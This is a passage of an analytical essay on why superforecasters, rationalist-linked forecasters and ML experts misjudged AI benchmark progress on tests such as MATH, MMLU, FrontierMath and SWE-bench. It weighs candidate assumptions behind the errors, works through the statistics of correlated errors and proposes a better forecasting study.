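Written reasons can therefore separate doubts about AI from doubts about the rules. They can also show which belief about AI led to a low forecast, if people recorded their reasons in enough detail before the result was known. Steinhardt's research group came closest to recording reasons this way.

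### Steinhardt's list of improvements

In July 2022 the group listed ways to improve on Minerva's MATH score of 50.3% and guessed how many points each might add. OpenAI then reached 69.6% with a version of GPT-4. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) estimated where the gain came from.

| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 (points) | Estimated contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
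| A better way than majority vote to choose among many answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| Training on more mathematical text | 5 | −1 |
| Better use of written-out working | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More training data for the larger model | not listed | 2 |

The contributions add up to 18 points, compared with an actual rise of 19.3. Steinhardt's median was only 3.4 points too high, but his individual guesses were less accurate than the total. OpenAI's improvement on majority vote counts as 0 because the question's rules excluded it. The 8 points for written-out working are his best guess. OpenAI had GPT-4 solve problems step by step, kept the solutions with correct answers and trained the model on them. OpenAI aimed only to teach it a format, but similar training had raised another model's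 score on easier school problems from 74% to 82%.

He found two omissions. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and he had not considered that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respect. OpenAI trained its model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. The two omissions nearly cancelled each other out. He would probably not have noticed either without a numbered list.

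In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from general improvements in language models. He was right, though he slightly underestimated their effect. He also gave a 65% chance that someone would combine Chinchilla's strengths with Minerva's, and a 20% chance that a system that looks up information would help. GPT-4 reached 86.4% without looking anything up or writing out its working.

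He is one ML researcher with unusual forecasting practice, so we can't infer from his list what others in the field believed, but we can compare their reasons with it.

### Steady points or an S-shaped curve

Todd says some of his forecasts were too low because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a formula that explains why:

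score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The curve is shallow near 0%, steepest at 50% and shallow again near 100%. Rearranging the formula gives:

score / (1 − score) = e<sup>α(C − D)</sup>

The left-hand side is the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. If capability rises by the same amount each year, the odds grow by the same factor each year. The example below starts at 2% and compares this pattern with two simpler rules.

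| Year | Adding two points a year | Doubling each year | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26.2% |

After one year, all three rules fit the data equally well. By the fourth year, adding two points a year gives a forecast 22 points below doubling and 16 points below the S-shaped curve. Doubling also fails by the sixth year, when it gives an impossible 128% and the S-shaped curve gives about 60%.

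Forecasts were too low on MATH, where scores started at 6.9%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they stood at about 72% after o3. Assuming that scores rise at a steady rate could produce both errors, since it should make forecasts too low when scores are low and too high when they approach the maximum. But Epoch AI reports that some respondents forecast too high on SWE-bench because they expected an S-shaped curve. They argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part, and forecast close to 90%.

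Hypermind's 2021 crowd did not forecast the same percentage-point gain every year either. Its MATH forecasts of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% imply that the odds of a correct answer would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 each year, which is fairly close to an S-shaped curve. But the crowd underestimated the speed. Minerva's score meant the odds had grown almost fourteenfold in little more than a year.

Mayland assumed that self-driving taxis' share of American ride-hailing trips would double every year. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The clearest sign that people expected steady yearly gains instead comes from the public on the same panel, whose median FrontierMath forecasts rise by 5.5 percentage points a year from 2025 to 2027 and then by 4 points a year.

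Todd's mistake was real, but it explains little of what the groups all got wrong, because knowing the right shape of the curve would not have been enough to forecast accurately. The AI Digest respondents' medians implied that the odds would roughly triple on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, counting from o3's score on the latter. The odds grew about 8.5-fold on Cybench and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench. The formula allows for this difference because α varies between benchmarks, but forecasters have to estimate α from few data. On FrontierMath, continuing along an S-shaped curve at the pace of late 2025 would have given about 77% by September 2026, but the best score was 94%.

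### Is a test that is hard for people hard for models?

Several forecasters in different communities based their forecasts on how difficult a test looked. Lifland and Steinhardt both did this with MATH in 2021. Three years later, AI Digest respondents cited the difficulty of Cybench instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Epoch AI found it unclear how they had turned that impression into a numerical forecast.

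If this assumption caused the errors, forecasts should be too low on tests that people find hard, and about right or too high on tests that people find easy. That was the pattern on MATH, Cybench and the Olympiad, which are hard for people and got forecasts that were too low. It was also the pattern on the CIFAR-10 question from 2021, where people easily recognise the slightly altered photographs and the crowd's forecast for AI was too high. But forecasters were 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, where the tasks are easy for people, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which requires a programmer.

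How hard a test is for humans does help to predict the order in which models master tests. OpenAI estimated, in an announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that the best human solvers need about six seconds for a problem on a test of school arithmetic, a minute on MATH, ten minutes on a qualifying contest for the American Olympiad team and 100 minutes at the International Olympiad. Models advanced through the four in that order, but it was a mistake to infer that each step would take years.

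Steinhardt's group avoided this in 2022 by studying how Minerva failed. When the smaller version tried each problem 256 times, it produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning on at least 68% of the problems. That was about 25 points above its score with majority voting. The group also estimated that calculation slips caused about 30% of the remaining errors. Both figures were evidence that large gains were close, however hard the problems looked.

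Mayland, a superforecaster, warned himself about the same assumption. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can excel at things people find hard and fail at things people find easy. Before settling on a number, he imagined that his forecast had failed, asked why, and concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it. His panel's typical forecasts were much lower than his.

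### New methods

Some forecasts seem to assume that AI developers will not find a new method before the deadline. The MATH paper's conclusion that large gains would need new algorithms is close to this assumption. In the 2022 tournament, one team suggested that a shortage of text might mean "text-oriented systems are hitting a wall", according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Another team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but Steinhardt assumes in his breakdown that it was larger than Minerva, which had nearly eight times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

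These teams were discussing the cost of the largest training run, not MATH or MMLU. If they reasoned the same way about benchmarks, their forecasts would have been accurate until a new method arrived, and then too low on every test where that method raised scores.

The June 2022 MATH result fits this pattern fairly well, because Minerva combined several recent techniques. The Olympiad result does too, because OpenAI said its model required going beyond training on answers that a program can mark right or wrong. But the second large MMLU miss does not fit, because GPT-4's gain came mostly from scale, which forecasters already knew about, and Hypermind's crowd was still 13.9 points too low. Steinhardt's list for MATH also contained only extensions of existing methods, and they were enough for an accurate forecast.

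Forecasters can also expect too much from new methods. Some AI Digest respondents thought that reasoning models, which were then new, would be especially good at SWE-bench, and they forecast too much progress.

### How many teams will try?

Steinhardt considered the possibility that a record would stand because nobody tried to beat it or published the attempt. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 whose language models had set broad records, about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is 18%. For large projects on mathematics he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two chances gives 6%, but he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%. He went higher because a bad year for one kind of paper would probably be a bad year for the other, and because some teams might not test their models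 on MATH.

The tournament teams raised a similar point about the computing power needed to train an image classifier. One team noted that OpenAI's public page for recording improvements had received no submissions. Another explained that for its lowest forecasts it had assumed nobody would work on the problem any further. AI Digest respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests attracts scrutiny.

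How much this matters depends on the size of the doubt. If a forecaster sees a 12% chance that no one makes progress, the overall median falls to the 43rd percentile of what they would expect if someone does, which on Steinhardt's figures lowers it by only about two points. If a Cybench respondent saw a 40% chance that no company would report a higher score, the median would fall to the 17th percentile. A doubt of that size could account for much of a 20-point miss, but we don't know how large the respondents' doubts were.

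Forecasters may also have overestimated how many teams it takes to set a record. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three people at OpenAI began work on its Olympiad model only a few months before the 2025 contest. Someone who counted active projects in 2022, or even in late 2024, would have missed this one.

The doubt may be justified on less popular tests. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, elifland (2022) asked Metaculus forecasters about the difficult questions in QuALITY, the reading test from the tournament. They forecast 80.6%, which was 10.9 points above the actual result of 69.7%. Companies may have lost interest in the test, though no published explanation confirms this. Steinhardt noticed a milder case on MMLU, where nobody had reported using already public techniques that would probably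 have raised the record.

### Fast progress and the older trend

The expectation that a burst of progress will fade appears in more communities than any other reason. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older one. Steinhardt assumed progress would be 60% as fast as before on MATH and 75% as fast on MMLU. In the 2022 tournament, a team discussing training efficiency wrote that such rapid gains "usually revert to the mean", although it also thought the technology was young enough for the gains to continue.

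That team was looking at a 44-fold improvement in seven years, which another team described as a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7 times a year. The superforecasters' low and high forecasts for 2024 and 2030 implied growth of only 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, so even their high case was slower than the past trend. The range for the tournament's experts, including those who worked on other risks, was 1.4 to 1.7. Teams made similar arguments about spending. One wrote that training costs seemed stuck at about $10 million, and another that "the days of 'easy money' may be over".

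A discussion in Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* contains a similar argument. One person suggested that, since all the forecasts had been too low, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Another replied that MATH and MMLU were only a few data points, and that an earlier review of Metaculus had found weak signs of the opposite error. The reply was reasonable at the time, before Prieto had looked at benchmarks separately.

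This assumption should make forecasts too low when a fast trend continues, and accurate when a burst really does fade. Both happened:

| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, MATH to June 2023 | 60% of the earlier pace | 55% |
| Steinhardt, MMLU to June 2023 | 75% of the earlier pace | 85% from his adjusted starting point, 131% from the official record |
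| Todd, FrontierMath to the end of 2026 | 32% | 40.7% a year early |
| AI Digest respondents, revenue in 2025 | Many expected growth of 2 to 3 times | About 4.8 times |

The two MMLU figures differ because Steinhardt started from the 74.2% he had calculated for Minerva and Chinchilla combined, not from the official record of 67.5%. On MATH, he expected progress to slow and was almost exactly right about how much. He had also raised his forecast a little to correct for his past errors, so it was not too low even though he expected slower progress.

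The panel's FrontierMath forecasts suggest a similar belief, even without written reasons. The experts' medians imply that the odds would grow 1.9-fold in the second half of 2025, then 1.65-fold a year to the end of 2027 and 1.35-fold a year to 2030. An S-shaped curve alone would not produce that slowdown, because the odds already allow for the ceiling. The experts must have expected AI progress to slow or thought the remaining problems were unusually hard.

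The assumption that a burst of progress will fade has the strongest evidence of being shared of the five, since an ML researcher, an effective altruist and tournament teams all wrote it down. But it was not always a mistake. A forecaster who never expected a burst to fade would have predicted 85.1% on MATH for June 2023, which was 15.5 points too high.

### What people leave unwritten

Most forecasters don't explain their forecasts. Only a few dozen of the 421 AI Digest respondents did. Of the 33 explanations for revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to revenue for the whole year, and 22 were too vague to classify. On RE-Bench, people with low forecasts made comments such as that their number was a naive guess. People who explain their forecasts have probably thought harder than the rest, so their reasons may not be typical.

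The published tournament quotations identify teams only by number, so they show that somebody held a belief but not whether superforecasters or experts held it more often. Each team's summary also combined the views of several people, who may have disagreed about which argument mattered.

Explanations written after the result are less reliable. These include Todd's account of his mistakes and Open Philanthropy's explanations for the worst Metaculus misses, which it calls only plausible. Even Steinhardt, who had his original text to consult, made his old forecast sound more cautious than it was. In 2023 he recalled finding a gain of 14 points on MATH easy to imagine. He did write that in 2022, but he also gave 21 points as the median gain if a large organisation tried, and put 14 at only the 25th percentile. He also recalled saying that a better-trained version of PaLM probably wouldn't appear,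 but he had written only that it was "not clear it will happen".

Some assumptions show up only in the numerical forecasts. RE-Bench has an estimated maximum score of 1.82, which Epoch AI calculated from limits given in the survey's background material. Some respondents forecast higher scores. They may have disagreed with the limits, but Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they never considered them. If everyone had overlooked the maximum but forecast a score below it, such as 1.1, the oversight would have gone unnoticed.

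## Lining up the errors by group and question

A forecaster's written reasons can show that they held a belief. If all three communities held the same belief and it biased their forecasts, they should also have made similar errors on the same questions. The table below covers benchmark questions that have known answers and a dated forecast from at least one community.

"Low" means a forecast was too low or, for the Olympiad, predicted too late a date for the gold medal. "Outside 90%" means the result fell outside the central 90% of the forecaster's probability. "Outside 80%" means it fell outside the central 80% but within the 90%. Entries without a percentage have no known interval, and a blank cell means no usable dated forecast exists.

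| Question | Superforecasters | Rationalist-linked forecasters | ML experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | | Low, outside 90% | |
| MMLU, June 2022 | | Low, outside 90% | |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | | Low | |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial), June 2022 | | Direction unclear | |
| MATH, June 2023 | | Low | High, inside 80% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | | Low | Low, inside 80% |
| MATH, 2024 | Low, outside 80% | Low | Low, inside 80% |
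| MMLU, 2024 | Low, outside 80% | | Low, inside 80% |
| QuALITY, 2024 | Low, inside 80% | | Low, inside 80% |
| MATH, June 2025 | | Low | |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Low, outside 90% | Low, inside 80% | Low, outside 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | | High | |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | | High, inside 80% | |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Low | Low, inside 80% | Low, inside 80% |
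| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | | Low, inside 80% | |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | | Low, inside 80% | |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | | Low, inside 80% | |

The crowds on Hypermind and Metaculus mix people of every kind, so they don't fit in any column. The table therefore omits the crowd's 37.6-point miss on MATH, though it includes Lifland's forecast on the same question. Lifland made or helped to make nine of the 15 forecasts in the rationalist-linked column, so the column is a poor sample of that community. His MATH forecast for 2024 had a June deadline, so it only roughly matches the tournament's question.

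The ML column has its own weaknesses. Steinhardt supplied both entries for June 2023, the tournament entries may come from fewer than ten AI specialists, and the FrontierMath entry comes from a panel whose experts were mostly not ML researchers.

The intervals for the tournament assume that the Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability of a score at least as high as the result. For the survey questions at the end of 2025, "inside 80%" means that most respondents' own 80% intervals contained the result. Epoch AI found that about 87% of intervals contained the result on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average is 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated intervals, although fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid interval. The OSWorld figure may also predate the correction of that benchmark's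 result.

### Counting agreement twice

Of the 26 entries with a clear direction, 23 are low and three are high. Many rows have only one entry, so this total is weak evidence about whether the communities agreed. Seven rows have entries from at least two communities, and in six of those every forecast was too low. The exception is MATH for June 2023, where Lifland's 2021 forecast was too low and Steinhardt's 2022 forecast was slightly too high.

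If the six questions were independent and a unanimous miss were equally likely to be high or low, the chance that all six would be low would be 1 in 64. But several questions depended on the same models. GPT-4 set the June 2023 MMLU record, and it and later language models raised the scores on all three of the tournament's benchmarks, so these four questions belong in one cluster. The Olympiad gold and the 2025 FrontierMath score form another, because both came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

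With two clusters, the chance rises to 1 in 4. Even that may be too low, since an early reasoning model, o1, had the highest MMLU score at the end of 2024. Merging the clusters for that reason would raise the chance to 1 in 2.

The evidence weakens this quickly in larger sets too. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, ten independent misses have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being underestimates. If the misses instead form three independent clusters, with every miss in a cluster going in the same direction, the chance is 1 in 8.

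The count is also sensitive to single rows. The survey respondents missed on FrontierMath by 0.7 points, or about two problems out of 300. If we count that as a hit, all three communities forecast too low in only two rows, and in one of those Lifland is the only rationalist-linked forecaster.

Clustering the questions can also go too far, because forecast errors can run in opposite directions even on benchmarks where models' scores are correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with those on the other three survey benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. Yet respondents forecast too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench in the same year.

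Counting directions also leaves out how surprised each group was. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, across the tournament's four AI outcomes, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts gave it 24.6%. If these are probabilities of progress at least as fast as the actual result, well-calibrated forecasts should average 50% over many questions. If the four questions are independent, the chance that well-calibrated probabilities add up to s or less is s⁴/24, for s up to 1. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.389, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and the experts' add up to 0.985, which has a chance of about 1 in 25.

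Those figures also hold only if the outcomes are independent. If one advance decided all four and made them equally surprising, an average as low as the superforecasters' would occur about one time in ten, and one as low as the experts' about one time in four. The real dependence is somewhere between these extremes, so the evidence is moderate against the superforecasters' forecasts and weak against the experts'.

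The intervals give a similar impression. Of the 19 entries with a known interval, six had results outside the central 80%, when we would expect about four from well-calibrated forecasts. All six forecasts were too low, which is more suspicious, but three of them come from one column of one tournament.

### How precise could a correlation be?

Even with perfectly independent questions, we would need far more of them to estimate error correlation. The usual method converts the correlation r into a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal:

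z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.8 and eight questions, z is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.98, which converts back to correlations from 0.22 to 0.96. That range is too wide to make the estimate much use. At the lower end, the three groups are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones and all miss on the same side 36% of the time. At the upper end, they are equivalent to barely more than one and all miss on the same side 86% of the time.

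The best-matched groups in the table share even fewer questions. We can convert both groups' probabilities for the tournament's four AI outcomes into percentiles, where a high percentile means progress was unexpectedly fast. The percentiles have a correlation of 0.97, because both groups found the Olympiad gold most surprising and QuALITY least, but the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to above 0.99. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes normally distributed percentiles and independent outcomes, and neither assumption holds. With only three independent questions, the formula would divide by zero and give no interval.

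Narrowing the interval around 0.8 to between 0.70 and 0.87 would take about 75 independent questions.

Two groups' errors might also be highly correlated only because the groups made nearly the same forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), superforecasters and experts on its panel differed on few questions, and where they did, the experts tended to expect more progress. Their medians for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 are only six minutes apart, so both will be too high or both too low unless the final figure falls between them.

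### What else could produce the pattern

Several features of benchmarks and of forecasting contests could tilt the table towards "low", or make the groups look more alike than they were.

Record scores can only rise, so before a question's deadline a forecast can be proved too low but not too high. Forecasters can allow for rising scores, so a complete set of questions that have reached their deadlines shouldn't be biased, but any earlier count would include too many low forecasts. The table therefore leaves out LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026, where forecasts from all three communities have already proved too low, and Samotsvety's forecast of the best MATH score in 2026.

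Benchmarks are also hard for current models by design, because researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass. The first scores may be low because few people have tried. In a comment under Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Owain Evans pointed out that the only MATH results available when people made their forecasts came from two models with basic methods. He added that a model that learns to do simple arithmetic or algebra reliably can suddenly attempt many more problems. Forecasters who treat the first score as a fair measure of ability will therefore tend to forecast too low. This could be a mistake the communities shared, since they could have known how little anyone had tried.

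Limits on the scale have a similar effect on the size of errors. When the best MATH score reached 94.8%, a forecast could be at most 5.2 points too high, but a forecaster who expected no progress after Minerva would have been 44.5 points too low. When scores are low, the existing record limits how much too high a forecast can be. Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% could have been at most 5.8 points too high, because models had already reached 6.9%, but it could have been up to 87.3 points too low. Average errors in points will therefore make forecasters look pessimistic even if they are too high as often as they are too low. Percentiles mostly avoid this problem, but near 100% the limit affects even the direction of errors, because hardly any sensible median can be higher than the result.

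The groups also forecast at different times. Earlier forecasters have less information and usually look more pessimistic when scores rise faster than expected. This explains the split on MATH for June 2023, since Minerva appeared between Lifland's forecast and Steinhardt's. Timing also affects the FrontierMath results. The survey's overall median was near-perfect, but Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it afterwards.

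Final forecasts on open platforms can be made as late as the day a question resolves. The MATH question that Barnett opened closed on that day, and the crowd's final forecast was a score of 95%, against an actual score of 94.8%.

Forecasters also read one another's reasoning. Lifland posted a link to his when he entered his forecasts on Hypermind, and superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments in the 2022 tournament. Sharing arguments makes groups more likely to agree, but it can make them either too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which way the most persuasive person errs.

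Publicity can also distort the record, because people write about large misses more often than accurate forecasts. Someone arguing that everyone underestimated AI has a reason to cite underestimates, while someone who thinks AI is overhyped has a reason to cite overestimates. Selection therefore always favours large misses, but it favours underestimates only when the claim that everyone underestimated AI is popular.

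Fixed lists of questions limit this problem. The table includes all four AI outcomes that the institute highlighted from the tournament and all five benchmarks in the 2025 survey. The expert panel's FrontierMath question is more open to selection because the panel asks several questions every month. Murphy and colleagues give the panel's forecasts question by question in an appendix, so someone could eventually score them all. Todd reviewed five of his own panel forecasts. Three results fell within his intervals, and he had forecast too little progress on the other two.

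These confounds could explain much of the skew in the table. They explain much less of the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022, because both groups faced the same benchmarks, ceilings and deadlines. Differences in what they had heard by the time they made their forecasts could still explain part of that gap.

### Which assumptions survive?

General pessimism about technology or AI doesn't explain the errors well. The superforecasters and experts who underestimated benchmark progress expected too much from clean technology, and Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd's underestimates were confined to benchmarks. By 2025, however, the underestimates seemed to extend beyond benchmarks. Todd reports that most panel forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of that year, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasters also underestimated revenue. A belief that only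 benchmark progress is slow can't explain those errors, but they aren't evidence of pessimism about technology in general either.

The assumption that tests hard for people are also hard for models could explain the errors only in mathematics. Besides the miss on OSWorld, both tournament groups forecast scores that were too low on QuALITY, a test of ordinary reading.

If forecasters expected scores to rise by a steady number of points, that would explain the errors somewhat better. The survey forecasts were too low on the four benchmarks whose scores started well below their maximum and too high on the one that started closest to it. MMLU is the main exception, because both groups forecast too low even though its record was already 67.5% when the tournament began.

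A failure to expect new methods can't explain the 2023 miss on MMLU. The expectation that few teams would try a benchmark or report results can explain at most the miss on Cybench, because MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath were among the tests that AI companies most wanted to do well on.

The remaining possibility is that forecasters expected a burst of progress to fade. This fits the tournament's low forecasts after Minerva and the panel's low forecasts for FrontierMath in 2025. But unbiased forecasters would be too low in both periods about one time in four, so the evidence that superforecasters and ML experts made this mistake is suggestive but weak.

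The assumption fits the rationalist-linked forecasters less well. After o3, the median survey respondent expected too much further progress on FrontierMath, which is the opposite of dismissing a jump as an exception. Perhaps many of them held the assumption in 2021 and later gave it up, but the table has only Lifland's forecasts from 2021, so we can't tell how common it was.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines early and those who expected them late were about equally accurate, but this is a poor test of beliefs about benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect human-level machines late because they distrust benchmarks as a guide to real ability. Such a person could still forecast very high scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has publicly argued for dates decades away, and Epoch AI says a central difference between his view and Lifland's is what they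 think benchmarks mean.

No assumption passes the tests for all three communities. The expectation that progress will slow passes for superforecasters and ML experts. Steady-point reasoning partly explains the errors on some benchmarks, and the other assumptions explain individual rows.

### A study that could tell

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to what we need, but it has no separate rationalist-linked group. Its results also become public while later rounds are still under way, so participants can learn what the other groups think.

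A better study would recruit enough people in each community that no single person could noticeably move a median. It would record each person's memberships before the first forecast. It would also analyse people who belong to two communities, such as Christiano, separately, because assigning them to either one would distort how similar the communities look.

All forecasters should see the same wording, starting score and deadline. In the 2025 survey, the organisers updated the starting score for SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72% several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents reasoned from the old score. The benchmark must also stay fixed. A major update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth use live data from the web, so Epoch AI warns that its scores are hard to compare over time.

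Participants should forecast at the same time, without seeing each other's answers. They could submit full probability distributions within two days, and the organisers would publish nothing until the questions resolved. With a longer window, news can come out while forecasts are still being collected, as happened when METR published its result for Mythos near the end of the panel's three-week survey on time horizons.

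To separate the assumptions, the benchmarks need to vary in how hard they are for people, how close scores are to zero or the maximum, and how heavily AI companies compete on them. The set should also include robotics, image robustness, costs and adoption. To prevent selection bias, the organisers could publish a long list of eligible questions and draw from it at random.

Before forecasting, each participant should give numerical estimates for the beliefs behind the forecast: how fast the odds of solving a problem will grow compared with last year, the chance that an important new method will arrive, and the chance that no strong team will report a score. Researchers could then check whether people who expected a slowdown consistently made larger errors. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they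 believe about other topics. But if it judges accuracy on only one cluster of surprisingly high scores, it will mostly identify whoever forecast highest.

The study also needs a mechanical forecast that continues the trend. The organisers must specify its formula and data in advance because, according to Epoch AI, people who extrapolated past improvement on RE-Bench seemed to get different answers. One rule could continue the previous year's growth in the odds of success, and another could predict no change. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either kind of rule.

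Comparing forecasts with a trend baseline would let researchers look for shared beliefs before any result is known. If all three groups forecast below the trend on nearly every question, they all expect slower progress than the trend implies. Once the results are in, researchers could check whether that expectation made the forecasts better or worse.

The remaining difficulty is that detecting a shared bias could take years. If the bias is as large as the typical random error, a group's forecasts will be too low on 84% of questions, and researchers would need about 15 independent clusters of questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the forecasts are too low on only 70% of questions, they would need nearly 50. If AI produces four developments a year that are independent enough to count as separate clusters, detecting the larger bias would take almost four years and detecting the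 smaller one about 12. Estimating an error correlation reasonably precisely would take about 19 years.
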